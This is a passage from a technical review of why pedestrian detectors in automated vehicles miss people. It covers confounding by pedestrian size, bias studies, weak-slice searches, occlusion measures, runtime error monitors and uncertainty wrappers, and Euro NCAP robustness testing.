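| | Large pedestrians missed | Small pedestrians missed | All pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 16 of 800 (2%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Night | 12 of 600 (2%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

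The detector misses 2 per cent of large pedestrians and 22 per cent of small ones, both by day and at night. The overall miss rate in the last column is 4 percentage points higher at night only because more of the pedestrians in the night data are small. With the daytime mix of sizes, the night miss rate would be 6 per cent, the same as by day. The night drives may have used wider roads, where people stand farther from the car and so appear smaller.

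This is confounding, a false or distorted association that arises because two descriptors vary together. A developer who responded to it by removing night from the ODD would still have a detector that misses 22 per cent of small pedestrians in daylight.

Confounding can equally flatter an object-level descriptor, as when most of the small pedestrians in a dataset also stand in the dark.

A different problem arises when one condition causes the other. Night lowers the contrast of many pedestrians, and low contrast may cause misses. Comparing day and night pedestrians of equal contrast would then remove the effect of night, even though night caused the low contrast. An engineer who wants to predict individual misses can use contrast and ignore the time of day, but an operator deciding whether to run a shuttle after dark needs the total effect of night, including the part that works through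 contrast.

### Children, skin tone and rain

Size could explain why detectors miss children more often than adults. Ponn and colleagues found that adults were roughly 10 per cent more likely to be detected than children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the performance of eight pedestrian detectors across demographic groups and found that all eight were significantly biased against children in dry weather.

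A researcher would have to compare children and adults of equal pixel height to find out whether detectors have trouble with children or with small figures in general. Training on more pictures of children could correct the first problem, but the second might need a sharper camera.

Li and colleagues also found that miss rates were higher in rain than in dry conditions for every demographic group, which they suggest could be due to drops on the camera. If so, the label "rain" is a proxy for an effect on the image, and a car that keeps its lens clean might not have the higher miss rate in the same downpour.

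Fewer detectors showed a statistically significant bias in rain, probably because there were fewer rainy images than dry ones. Three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer showed a significant bias by age, and the two detectors with a significant bias by skin tone in dry weather no longer had one. But the difference in miss rate between children and adults changed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, and when a gap stays the same size but loses significance, the sample is usually smaller.

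The increase in misses seems to conflict with the table from nuScenes, where rain changed recall by only 1 point for two of the three detectors. The most likely reason is that nuScenes contains little heavy rain. Both datasets use the word "rain", which covers both light and heavy rain.

### Several descriptors at once

One way to handle descriptors that vary together is to put them all into one statistical model. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, did this for pedestrians in nuScenes with three camera detectors and three lidar detectors. They first measured how strongly each descriptor alone was associated with misses. Then they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from all the descriptors whether a detector would find a given pedestrian. They used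 a method called SHAP to divide each of the forest's predictions into contributions from each descriptor.

The camera detectors found 52 to 57 per cent of pedestrians. In all the analyses of these detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most, while weather, time and location mattered little.

The lidar detectors found 63 to 85 per cent of the people and had different weaknesses from the camera detectors. They were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were walking. For two of the three detectors, occlusion, speed and posture also had large weights in the forest model. An ODD with object-level descriptors drawn from camera studies would omit posture and speed.

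Part of the contrast between cameras and lidar may come from the scoring. A detection counted as correct if it placed the pedestrian within 2 metres of the true position on the ground. A camera detector estimates distance from the image, and a 5 per cent error is 1 metre at 20 metres but 2 metres at 40. It can therefore locate a distant pedestrian correctly in the image and still be scored as having missed them. Lidar rarely has this problem because it measures distance directly.

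The results for the third lidar detector, PointPillars, give reason for caution about the method. Taken one at a time, posture, speed and occlusion seemed to matter most. The random forest instead relied on the length of the pedestrian's box, distance and location, and to some extent on dew point and wind direction. There is no obvious reason why dew point should affect whether lidar detects a pedestrian. The weather values stay constant during each 20-second scene, so the forest may have used them to identify scenes where PointPillars did badly. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that several models can predict equally well for different reasons, and that the forest's explanations are not necessarily causal.

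Their finding on weather is limited, as they acknowledge. The data contain about 6,000 samples from only 150 scenes. The worst visibility was 6.3 kilometres, far better than in haze or fog, and the heaviest rain was 3.4 mm/h, little more than ISO's example of light rain. The lowest temperature was 21.7°C. The study shows that object-level descriptors matter more than mild differences in weather, but it provides almost no evidence about storms, fog or snow.

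### Automatic searches for weak slices

A large set of descriptors has too many combinations to inspect by hand. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated both the labelling and the search. They took their attributes from the kind of pedestrian ontology that Herrmann and colleagues had built.

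A program cuts each pedestrian out of the image and discards the small ones. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, then estimates each remaining pedestrian's age group, gender, skin colour and clothing colour, and whether the pedestrian is blurry. The driving dataset BDD100K already includes labels for occlusion, so it does not need to be estimated there.

A search program called SliceLine then forms a slice for every attribute value and every pair of values, and ranks the slices by

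score = 0.95 × (e_S − e) ÷ e − 0.05 × (N − n) ÷ n

where e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the average error rate, n is the number of pedestrians in the slice and N is the number in the dataset. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. A slice with twice the average error and a tenth of the data scores 0.5. One with three times the average error and a fiftieth of the data scores −0.55, so the search prefers broad weaknesses to severe but rare ones. It also stops at pairs, so it would miss a weakness that needs three conditions together.

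CLIP makes mistakes, and these blur the difference between slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated how often it was right by having people check 60 pictures for each attribute value. They then corrected the error rates:

corrected error = (e_yes × p_no − e_no × (1 − p_yes)) ÷ (p_yes + p_no − 1)

Here e_yes and e_no are the detector's error rates on pedestrians with and without the label, and p_yes and p_no are the shares of those two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. Suppose CLIP labelled 80 per cent of each group correctly, and the detector misses 14 per cent of the pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" and 8 per cent of the others. The formula then gives miss rates of 16 per cent for pedestrians who actually wear dark clothing and 6 per cent for the rest.

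This calculation assumes that the detector does equally well on correctly and incorrectly labelled people of the same kind. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that this assumption doesn't always hold. This is unsurprising, since a dim and crowded picture is hard for both the detector and the labelling model.

The correction was tested on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities whose true attributes were known. The model under test often failed to recognise people in hats as people. For women in hats, the uncorrected error rate was 38 per cent, the corrected rate 61 per cent and the true rate 69 per cent. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected rate was too high, at 69 per cent against a true rate of 51 per cent. The ranking of slices was more reliable than the individual rates. The seven slices ranked worst included the six that a search with perfect labels would have ranked worst.

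### The weak slices and their labels

Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for weak slices in three models. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects, while SETR and Panoptic-FCN assign each pixel to a class. Panoptic-FCN ran on RailSem19, a dataset of railway scenes. The average errors in this table are derived from the differences the group published.

| Model and dataset | Average error | Weak slice | Pedestrians in slice | Corrected error |
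|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% |
| | | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| | | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| | | Dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% |
| | | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young | 541 | 86.6% |
| | | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

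The first three rows are strange because all five of the worst slices for Faster R-CNN include "not blurry", which would suggest that the detector had more trouble with sharp pedestrians than with blurred ones. Inaccurate labels probably explain this. When people checked CLIP's labels for BDD100K pedestrians, only 48 per cent of the "not blurry" labels were correct, compared with 71 per cent of the "blurry" labels.

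With these two values, the denominator of the correction formula is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19. Dividing the observed gap between the two groups by 0.19 makes it about five times as large. Since each share comes from only 60 pictures, the true multiplier could easily be anywhere from 4 to 10. A chance difference of 1 or 2 percentage points could then look like a serious weakness.

The last row has a similar fault. The performance drop the group lists for young people with dark skin implies a corrected error of about 110 per cent, which is impossible, and the table shows it as 100.

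The result for skin colour should also be treated with caution, but not dismissed. On Cityscapes, the street dataset from which CityPersons comes, CLIP was right about only 55 per cent of the people it labelled as dark-skinned. Many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, and CLIP may have mistaken people in shadow for people with dark skin. The slice could reflect poor light, a skin-tone bias or both. Measuring the light on each pedestrian would help to separate these two causes.

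Occlusion is the most credible weakness in the table, because its labels came with the dataset and controlled experiments also support it. However, the published slice combines occlusion with "not blurry", so it does not isolate the effect of occlusion.

The most telling evidence about size is that Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians before their search, partly because size can be so strongly related to errors that it would dominate the results. The search did not include weather or time of day as attributes, so it could not show whether descriptors of the person predict misses better than descriptors of the scene do.

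### Which missed pedestrians matter

A missed pedestrian on a distant pavement and one directly in front of the bumper count equally in a miss rate. The usual CityPersons benchmark makes this problem worse by testing only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible, so it can exclude a person standing just ahead of the car who is partly hidden by somebody else.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, sorted each pedestrian both by what hides them and by how close they are. They used the pixel labels in Cityscapes, which show which person or object each pixel belongs to. If a pedestrian's own pixels fill less than 60 per cent of their bounding box, the pedestrian may be occluded, and the labels of the other pixels in the box show what is hiding them.

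| Category | Meaning | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and close | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible and farther away | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Hidden by scenery such as cars, signs or plants, or cut off by the frame | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |

An occlusion ratio of 0.5 would describe people in any of the last three categories. The cause is worth recording because a person hidden by a crowd often stands beside someone whom the detector does find, and the car may brake for the group. A child behind a parked van has no such companion. (Anyone who reuses the rules should check them first, since the printed inequality for crowds selects people whose own pixels make up most of the human pixels in the box, the opposite of what the description requires.)

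The border between foreground and background is the distance an automated car needs to stop from 30 km/h:

distance = 2 + 4 + v² ÷ (2μg) + v × t

The 2 metres are a safety margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With a speed v of 8.33 m/s, a slippery road (friction μ of 0.3), gravity g of 9.81 m/s² and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, the car travels 3.3 metres during processing and 11.8 metres while braking. Feifel and colleagues rounded these distances up to 4 and 12 metres, which brought the total to 22 metres. At that distance, a 1.7-metre pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in Cityscapes images.

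This is one of the few object-level limits whose justification doesn't depend on the detector. Like the Caltech size limits, it depends on speed. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, or about 93 pixels, and many of the "background" pedestrians would count as urgent.

The group trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. It scored them by the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The designs' average scores ranged from 3.8 to 5.2 per cent for people in the foreground and from 9.0 to 12.4 per cent for people in the background. The design that did worst on the usual benchmark came second in the foreground, though the differences there were within the margin of error. Choosing a detector by the usual benchmark mostly means choosing one that is good at finding people in the distance.

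When Feifel and colleagues lowered the required confidence far enough, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven each missed one. Lowering it also caused false alarms, and even the best detector reported about one non-existent pedestrian for every two images.

Those results are encouraging for the easiest cases. The foreground category excludes anyone heavily hidden, so a child who emerges from behind a van 10 metres ahead falls under environmental occlusion instead. Feifel and colleagues give no miss rates for the three occlusion categories, which are likely to contain the most dangerous misses.

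### Misses that the descriptors do not explain

Object-level descriptors can also help engineers find errors that should not happen. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) lists "visual detection impairing factors": the position and size of the bounding box, distance, the number of visible pixels, occlusion, and contrast with the background. It includes three measures of contrast, taken over the whole silhouette, for each body part, and along the edges. These measures can give different results, for example when somebody in a white shirt and black trousers stands in front of a grey wall.

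Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, trained a classifier that uses only visual factors that impair detection to predict whether a pedestrian is detectable. If the classifier predicts a detection but the detector under test misses the person, poor visibility does not sufficiently explain the miss, and the cause may lie in the training data. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, this method revealed biases related to pose, ethnicity and geographical location.

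Engineers can reasonably limit the ODD or lower the vehicle's speed when a detector misses people who are too small or too well hidden. But if it misses clearly visible people because of their ethnicity, engineers should fix the detector rather than write the weakness into an ODD.

The bias by location is another reason not to rely on size, distance, occlusion and contrast alone. Location is a scene-level attribute, and here it provided information about misses that those descriptors did not.

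### The direct comparison

The question of whether added descriptors predict errors better than scene attributes do has a fairly simple test:

1. Collect labelled drives in a wide range of conditions and record which objects the detector misses.
2. Set aside some complete drives.
3. On the remaining drives, train a model to predict each miss from scene-level attributes alone.
4. Train a second model that also receives image-level descriptors, and a third that receives object-level descriptors as well.
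5. Compare the three models' predictions on the drives set aside.

Each drive has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames show the same people and parked cars, so a model trained on one frame can do well on the next by memorising them. The scene attributes should also be as precise as possible, such as rain in mm/h, because doing better than a bare "rain" label proves little.

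Accuracy is a poor way to compare the models. In the invented example of day and night, a model that always predicts "found" is right 92 per cent of the time but never identifies a miss. A better measure is how often a model gives a randomly chosen missed pedestrian a higher risk than a randomly chosen found one, with ties counted as half. On this measure, a model that uses only day or night scores 57 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, while one that uses only size scores 79 per cent. Adding day or night to the size model brings no improvement.

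There is no known published example of this full test on driving data. Ponn and colleagues come closest, having trained a random forest on 15 of their attributes, drawn from all levels, to predict whether RetinaNet would find an object. Its predictions were correct 82.6 per cent of the time. The forest's average output was 0.63, which suggests that always predicting "found" would be right for about 63 per cent of objects.

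No forest was trained on scene attributes alone, but the other results allow a rough estimate of how accurate one would be. RetinaNet's recall differed by 11 points between night and day. If its overall recall was about 63 per cent, it was at least 52 per cent both at night and by day. A model given only the time of day would therefore predict "found" for every object and be right about 63 per cent of the time. The same holds for location and for rain. Combinations of scene attributes might do a little better but would probably not come near 82.6 per cent.

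That is decent evidence for the added descriptors, but some of the gain doesn't come from size or occlusion. The forest also used each object's class (car, pedestrian or animal) as an input, and recall differed enormously between classes. Ponn and colleagues also divided the data by image instead of by drive. Their images from each camera are about a second apart, so the same waiting pedestrian could appear in both parts, which would inflate the result.

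The comparison also needs many more drives in bad weather. Object-level descriptors vary within every frame, so a few hundred scenes provide plenty of large, small, hidden and visible pedestrians. Rain, however, usually stays the same throughout a scene. If a tenth of the 150 scenes that Kuznietsov and colleagues used were rainy, their estimate of rain's effect would depend on just 15 rainy scenes, even if those scenes contained thousands of pedestrians.

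## Predicting perception errors during operation

Researchers can study missed pedestrians in labelled recordings because annotators have marked every pedestrian. A car on the road has only its sensor data and its detector's output. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box, so the car has no pixel height, occlusion ratio or contrast for that person.

Suppose the detector in the earlier night scene finds the pedestrian under the lamp but misses the one beside the van. A monitor that collects object-level descriptors from the detector's output would record one near, unobstructed, high-contrast pedestrian, and nothing in this record would indicate a problem.

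A scene can even look easier in the detector's output as the detector gets worse. In the earlier example, the detector missed 2 per cent of near, lit pedestrians and 60 per cent of far, dark ones. If a street has equal numbers of both, far pedestrians make up only 29 per cent of those detected. If the miss rate for far pedestrians rises to 90 per cent, their share falls to 9 per cent.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, call missed objects silent errors for this reason. A second sensor can check a detection, but when an object is missed there is no detection to check. The car could measure the contrast around a missed pedestrian only if something had already located the pedestrian, which lidar points or a track from a second earlier can sometimes do.

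Object-level descriptors suit specification and testing better than live monitoring. An ODD can require the detector to find pedestrians who are at least 40 pixels tall and no more than half hidden, and testers can check this on labelled data. But the car cannot check, as it drives, that every pedestrian around it is within those limits. It can, however, calculate image-level descriptors such as brightness or blur for every frame, even one with no detections.

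### Image quality and the confidence threshold

Kees and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built a live monitor from 12 image-level properties, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A small neural network learns how common each combination of values is in the detector's training images. It then gives each new frame a score L, which is low for unusual combinations. The score sets the confidence that a detection needs:

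threshold = ½ + ½ × tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)), up to a maximum of 0.7

A frame that scores 36 or more keeps the usual threshold of 0.7. At a score of 33, the threshold is 0.5, and at 23 it is 0.05, so the car accepts almost any pedestrian detection.

With a YOLOv11 detector on BDD100K, this raised average recall per frame from 0.428 to 0.474 and lowered precision from 0.996 to 0.984, a good trade-off for a safety function. However, Kees and colleagues set the midpoint to 33, roughly the median score of the training images, so the threshold drops for more than half of ordinary frames. They compared the method only with a fixed threshold of 0.7, and a lower fixed threshold might have done as well without scoring each image.

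Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, included a baseline that used one lower threshold for all images. They applied 17 kinds of artificial damage to COCO images and scored a person detector by F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 was 0.641 with a threshold chosen on clean images, 0.654 with the single lower threshold, and 0.660 with a threshold adapted to each image. The single lower threshold therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from adapting the threshold to each image.

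The monitor also scores unfamiliar images as poor, even when they come from a new camera and are perfectly clear. Kees and colleagues trained it on American recordings, and it gave many European images lower scores. They suggest measuring quality inside each bounding box in future, since local quality may matter more for pedestrians. This would partly bring back the missing-object difficulty, because only some missed pedestrians have a low-confidence candidate box, which the threshold normally discards.

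### The uncertainty wrapper

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany uses measured conditions to estimate how likely an error is. Its "uncertainty wrapper" is separate software around a neural network, which it treats as a black box. The wrapper has two parts:

- A quality model measures factors such as rain, haze or dirt on the lens, and a decision tree converts them into an error probability.
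- A scope model checks whether the network is being used where its developers intended, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany.

The wrapper combines the results into one estimate. This division matches two ways an ODD can fail to protect a vehicle, since a car can be outside its ODD or inside it in poor conditions.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether darkness exceeds a certain level and then whether haze does. Each path ends in a leaf, a group of similar cases. The developers run the network on fresh labelled data, count its errors in each leaf, and take a cautious upper limit on the error rate as that leaf's error probability. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the standard formula gives about 3.8 per cent for a leaf with 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 3.4 per cent for a leaf with no errors in 200.

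In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the wrapper on traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German sign, and added nine types of defect: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They used historical weather records and street locations to combine these defects realistically. The network had to name the sign in each picture, and it was wrong 7.9 per cent of the time on the ten-frame test series.

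The group scored the wrapper with the Brier score, the average of

(predicted error probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the network was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower is better. Predicting the average error rate of 7.9 per cent for every picture would score 0.0726, which is a useful baseline.

Groß and colleagues also combined the network's predictions for successive frames of the same sign by voting, which cut the error rate to 5.6 per cent. They compared several ways of estimating the probability that the result of the vote is wrong.

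| What the network decides from | How the error probability is estimated | Brier score | Score for always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | Wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 |
| Vote over frames | Wrapper, current frame only | 0.0498 | 0.0526 |
| Vote over frames | Product of the frames' probabilities | 0.0490 | 0.0526 |
| Vote over frames | Highest of the frames' probabilities | 0.0588 | 0.0526 |
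| Vote over frames | Lowest of the frames' probabilities | 0.0481 | 0.0526 |
| Vote over frames | Wrapper with information about earlier frames | 0.0356 | 0.0526 |

Multiplying the frames' error probabilities assumes that the errors are independent. Two frames that each have a 10 per cent chance of error would then have a 1 per cent chance of both being wrong. But dirt on the lens affects both frames, so this method was badly overconfident. The wrapper that used information about earlier frames had the best score and no measurable overconfidence.

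Image-level descriptors helped little in the first row. The wrapper had exact values for all nine defects, because the researchers had added the defects themselves, but it scored only 9 per cent better than predicting the average every time. The large improvement in the last row came mostly from the network's own answers. Adding just the share of frames that agreed with the vote improved the score from 0.0498 to 0.0370.

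This result may not carry over to pedestrians. Every picture contained a sign, so the network could misclassify a sign but could not miss one. A detector that finds a pedestrian in only some frames would give a similar warning, but one that misses the pedestrian in every frame would give no warning because its output is consistent.

The 99.9 per cent confidence is also probably too high. The data for estimating the leaves' error rates came from 392 series, each altered in 28 ways. Two hundred cases in a leaf could come from a handful of signs, but the standard formula assumes they are independent. The experiment also left out the scope model because all the pictures were within the intended scope.

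### Hard boundaries

A decision tree's estimate changes abruptly at its thresholds. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, it might give an error probability of 8 per cent at 14.9 metres and 20 per cent at 15.1. A car that acts on the estimate could brake and release repeatedly because of tiny errors in measured distance. An ODD limit stated as a single number has the same weakness.

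*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) compared five methods of softening those boundaries, using simulated pedestrians within 25 metres of a car. A random forest averages many trees with different boundaries. A fuzzy tree sends a case down two branches at once and weights the results, so a pedestrian on the boundary in the example would get an uncertainty estimate of 14 per cent. A soft tree does much the same with a smooth curve. The other two methods average several fuzzy or soft trees.

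| Method | Brier score | Part of the score due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.0007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.1126 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.1232 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.1624 |

Only the random forest scored better than the ordinary tree, and only slightly. Gerber and colleagues concluded that all the softer methods were much less reliable and biased towards overconfidence, so they recommend none of them in general.

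The calibration figures probably exaggerate this drawback. The usual formula groups cases with the same predicted probability and compares that probability with the group's actual error rate. A tree has few leaves, so its groups are large. Softer methods give almost every case its own probability, and a group of one case has an error rate of 0 or 100 per cent, so even a sound prediction of 20 per cent looks wrong. The soft tree's figures fit this explanation, since poor calibration accounts for almost all of its score. Sorting the predictions into ten or twenty bands first would give a fairer comparison. Until someone does that, a random forest is a reasonable choice where abrupt changes would cause trouble.

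The ordinary tree scored 40 per cent better than predicting the average, compared with 9 per cent in the traffic-sign experiment. One likely reason is that its inputs included each pedestrian's distance and occlusion as well as the weather, although the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. Gerber and colleagues took distance and occlusion from the simulator, which records them even for pedestrians the detector misses, whereas a real car would have to estimate them.

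### Occlusion from two distance estimates

Onyenweaku and colleagues estimate occlusion without training a model on occlusion labels, by comparing two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. The first comes from the height of the pedestrian's box, as in the pinhole formula. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from Depth Anything V2, a neural network that estimates how far away each pixel is. For a fully visible person the two estimates roughly agree. If a van hides the person's legs, the box usually still covers the whole body, because the detector learned from boxes drawn that way, but the nearest surface now belongs to the van, so the second estimate is shorter. In one KITTI image the estimates for a partly hidden pedestrian were 20.8 metres from height and 13.6 metres from depth.

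The method needs only a simple product:

score = nearest depth in the box × height of the box in pixels

The score is the measured distance times the person's height in pixels. For an unobstructed person, it equals the focal length times the person's real height, whatever the distance. The two pedestrians in the night scene would both score about 2,040 if nothing stood in front of them (12 × 170 and 60 × 34). If the van in front of the second pedestrian is 45 metres away, the measured distance is the van's, and the score drops to 1,530 (45 × 34). A low score therefore indicates occlusion.

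Onyenweaku and colleagues report an AUC of 0.909 on KITTI for separating heavily occluded pedestrians from fully visible ones. AUC, the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, is the measure suggested earlier for comparing predictions of misses. An AUC of 0.909 means that the score correctly identifies the occluded pedestrian in 90.9 per cent of random pairs of one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The AUC was 0.775 for partly occluded pedestrians.

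Occluded pedestrians in KITTI are farther away on average, so the score might have measured only distance. Comparing pedestrians at similar distances rules this out.

| Distance | AUC of the occlusion score | AUC of distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0.917 | 0.594 |
| 10–20 m | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 0.925 | 0.469 |
| All | 0.909 | 0.624 |

The nearest band contains only ten heavily occluded people, so its figure is the least certain.

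These results cover only pedestrians that the detector found. It missed 27 per cent of those largely occluded, 10 per cent of those partly occluded and 3 per cent of those visible. The largely occluded pedestrians it found were probably less hidden than those it missed, or stood out better from their surroundings, so leaving out the missed ones makes the test easier. To check this, Onyenweaku and colleagues calculated the score for all 709 annotated pedestrians in the test images, using the annotators' boxes, and the AUC fell only to 0.888.

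The check shows that selecting easier cases did not inflate the result much. The method still does not cover pedestrians missed on the road, where no annotator has drawn a box. A car could use the score to slow down near a pedestrian it has detected and identified as half hidden, but not to detect a second pedestrian whom the van hides more completely.

The method is also not yet ready for use in a car. It ranks pedestrians by occlusion but does not give an occlusion ratio, so it cannot check whether a pedestrian is within a limit such as 0.5. The depth network took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor. All the real test images were taken by day. The score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes on a recording from a robot with a low-mounted camera. The result depends on the depth network's errors being proportional to distance, and engineers would have to check this again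 for each new camera position.

### Reading scene attributes from images

An onboard monitor also needs the scene-level attributes, but a car's rain sensor and map do not cover all of them. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, could fill the gaps without separate training for each attribute. Ünal and colleagues tested four such models on their 232 operating-domain concepts and measured recall, the share of pictures in which the model named the intended concept.

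| Model | All concepts | Road markings | Weather | Trigger conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o's recall rose from 0.40 with a plain list of all the concepts to 0.73 when the researchers split the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and told each to reason step by step. This required sending every picture five times with more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions, which is hard to do several times a second in a moving car.

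Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to act as a car's only ODD sensor, because a missed condition could let the system switch on where it is unsafe. They recommend using the models offline, where people can correct mistakes, for instance to survey a route beforehand. That seems right for these models, but all four date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

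Recall also doesn't count false alarms, which would make a car stop for no reason. The researchers couldn't tell whether a model's other answers were wrong because each picture had only one labelled concept. On Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with fuller labels and easier categories, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92. Gemini had a higher recall of 0.98 but a lower precision of 0.71.

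### Learned failure predictors

Other researchers don't use named descriptors. They train a second network to recognise when the detector is failing, usually from the detector's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before it outputs boxes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains its predictor directly on whether the detector missed a person, and *TRIM* (2026) uses sequences of activations to look for missed objects in lidar data. These methods partly avoid the missing-object difficulty because the predictor learns from labelled misses in training and needs no box for the missed object during driving.

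Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a predictor to flag any frame in which a detector missed at least one object. On KITTI, its AUC was 0.91 for one detector and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.74 for a predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, it had almost no advantage, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.72 compared with 0.80 and 0.70.

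Keser and Knoll did not test image quality or the number of objects in the frame as baselines. The number of objects matters because a detector has more chances to miss something on a busy street. If a detector misses 5 per cent of objects at random, it will miss at least one in 64 per cent of frames with 20 objects but in only 10 per cent of frames with two. A predictor could therefore do fairly well just by recognising busy streets.

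*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* compares a monitor trained on the detector's features with several image-quality models, testing how well each separates clean COCO images from damaged ones. At the highest level of damage, the monitor had an AUC of 0.97 and the best image-quality model had 0.86. At the lowest level, the AUCs were 0.89 and 0.74. However, the test measures how well each method recognizes damaged images, which is different from predicting detector errors, because a detector can still find every object in a slightly damaged image or miss a person in a clean one.

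The closest comparison with real driving errors comes from Becker, Weiss and Hübner, whose monitor uses a detector's internal features for one image to predict how recall, precision and false alarms would vary with the confidence threshold in similar conditions. They tested it on 9,087 BDD100K images in six groups (city streets, highways and residential roads, each by day and by night), comparing the predictions with the detector's actual results for each group. The figures for detecting people cover only the three groups with enough people in them. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual curves, so lower is better.

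| Prediction from | Vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all groups | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Brightness of the image | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Detector features | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Detector features, used to guess the group and look up its curves | 0.024 | 0.030 |

On this test the learned monitor predicts with 16 per cent less error than brightness for vehicles and 11 or 12 per cent less for people. But when Becker and colleagues weighted the groups by their number of images, the difference for vehicles was too small to be sure of, because brightness did better on city streets. Brightness is also only one aspect of image quality. A baseline that included contrast, sharpness and noise as well, like the set of 12 properties Kees and colleagues use, might predict as well as the monitor.

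The design of the test helps the lookup, so its success is only limited evidence in favour of scene-level attributes. Every image in a group has the same correct answer, so a method that identifies the group gets nearly full marks, and detecting that one city image is badly blurred does not improve a monitor's score. The groups also differ in object size. By day, 74 per cent of people on highways were less than 32 pixels tall at the detector's input, compared with 63 per cent on city streets, so the scene label's predictive power is probably due in part to object size.

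Becker and colleagues defined the groups by road type and time of day after finding that weather had little effect. Daytime rain, snow and cloud changed the detector's behaviour for vehicles by about as much as it varied between two samples of the same conditions, while night changed it by roughly four times as much or more. The labels don't record intensity, so the effect of heavy rain or snow remains largely unknown from this result, and there were too few foggy images to judge the effect of fog.

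Using the monitor to set the confidence threshold raised F1 by only 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people. A learned monitor also provides no limit that an engineer can write into an ODD, and it needs retraining whenever the detector changes. Brightness or blur length predicts errors somewhat less well, but a test engineer can reproduce a given value of either on a track.

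## Track tests of production sensors and vehicles

On a test track, a laboratory can switch off the lights, choose a dummy's clothing and drive a production car towards the dummy to see whether it brakes in time. The test includes the car's real windscreen, lens, software and brakes, most of which experiments on edited photographs leave out. But each result requires a physical run, so testers can try far fewer conditions.

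### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP has tested automatic emergency braking since 2014. In one standard test, an adult dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at a set speed between 10 and 60 km/h. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that manufacturers can tune a system to do well in such tests without making it equally reliable outside them. The team tried small changes to the tests on four vehicles. Some that had scored well braked much less after the testers added a parked car or a few traffic cones.

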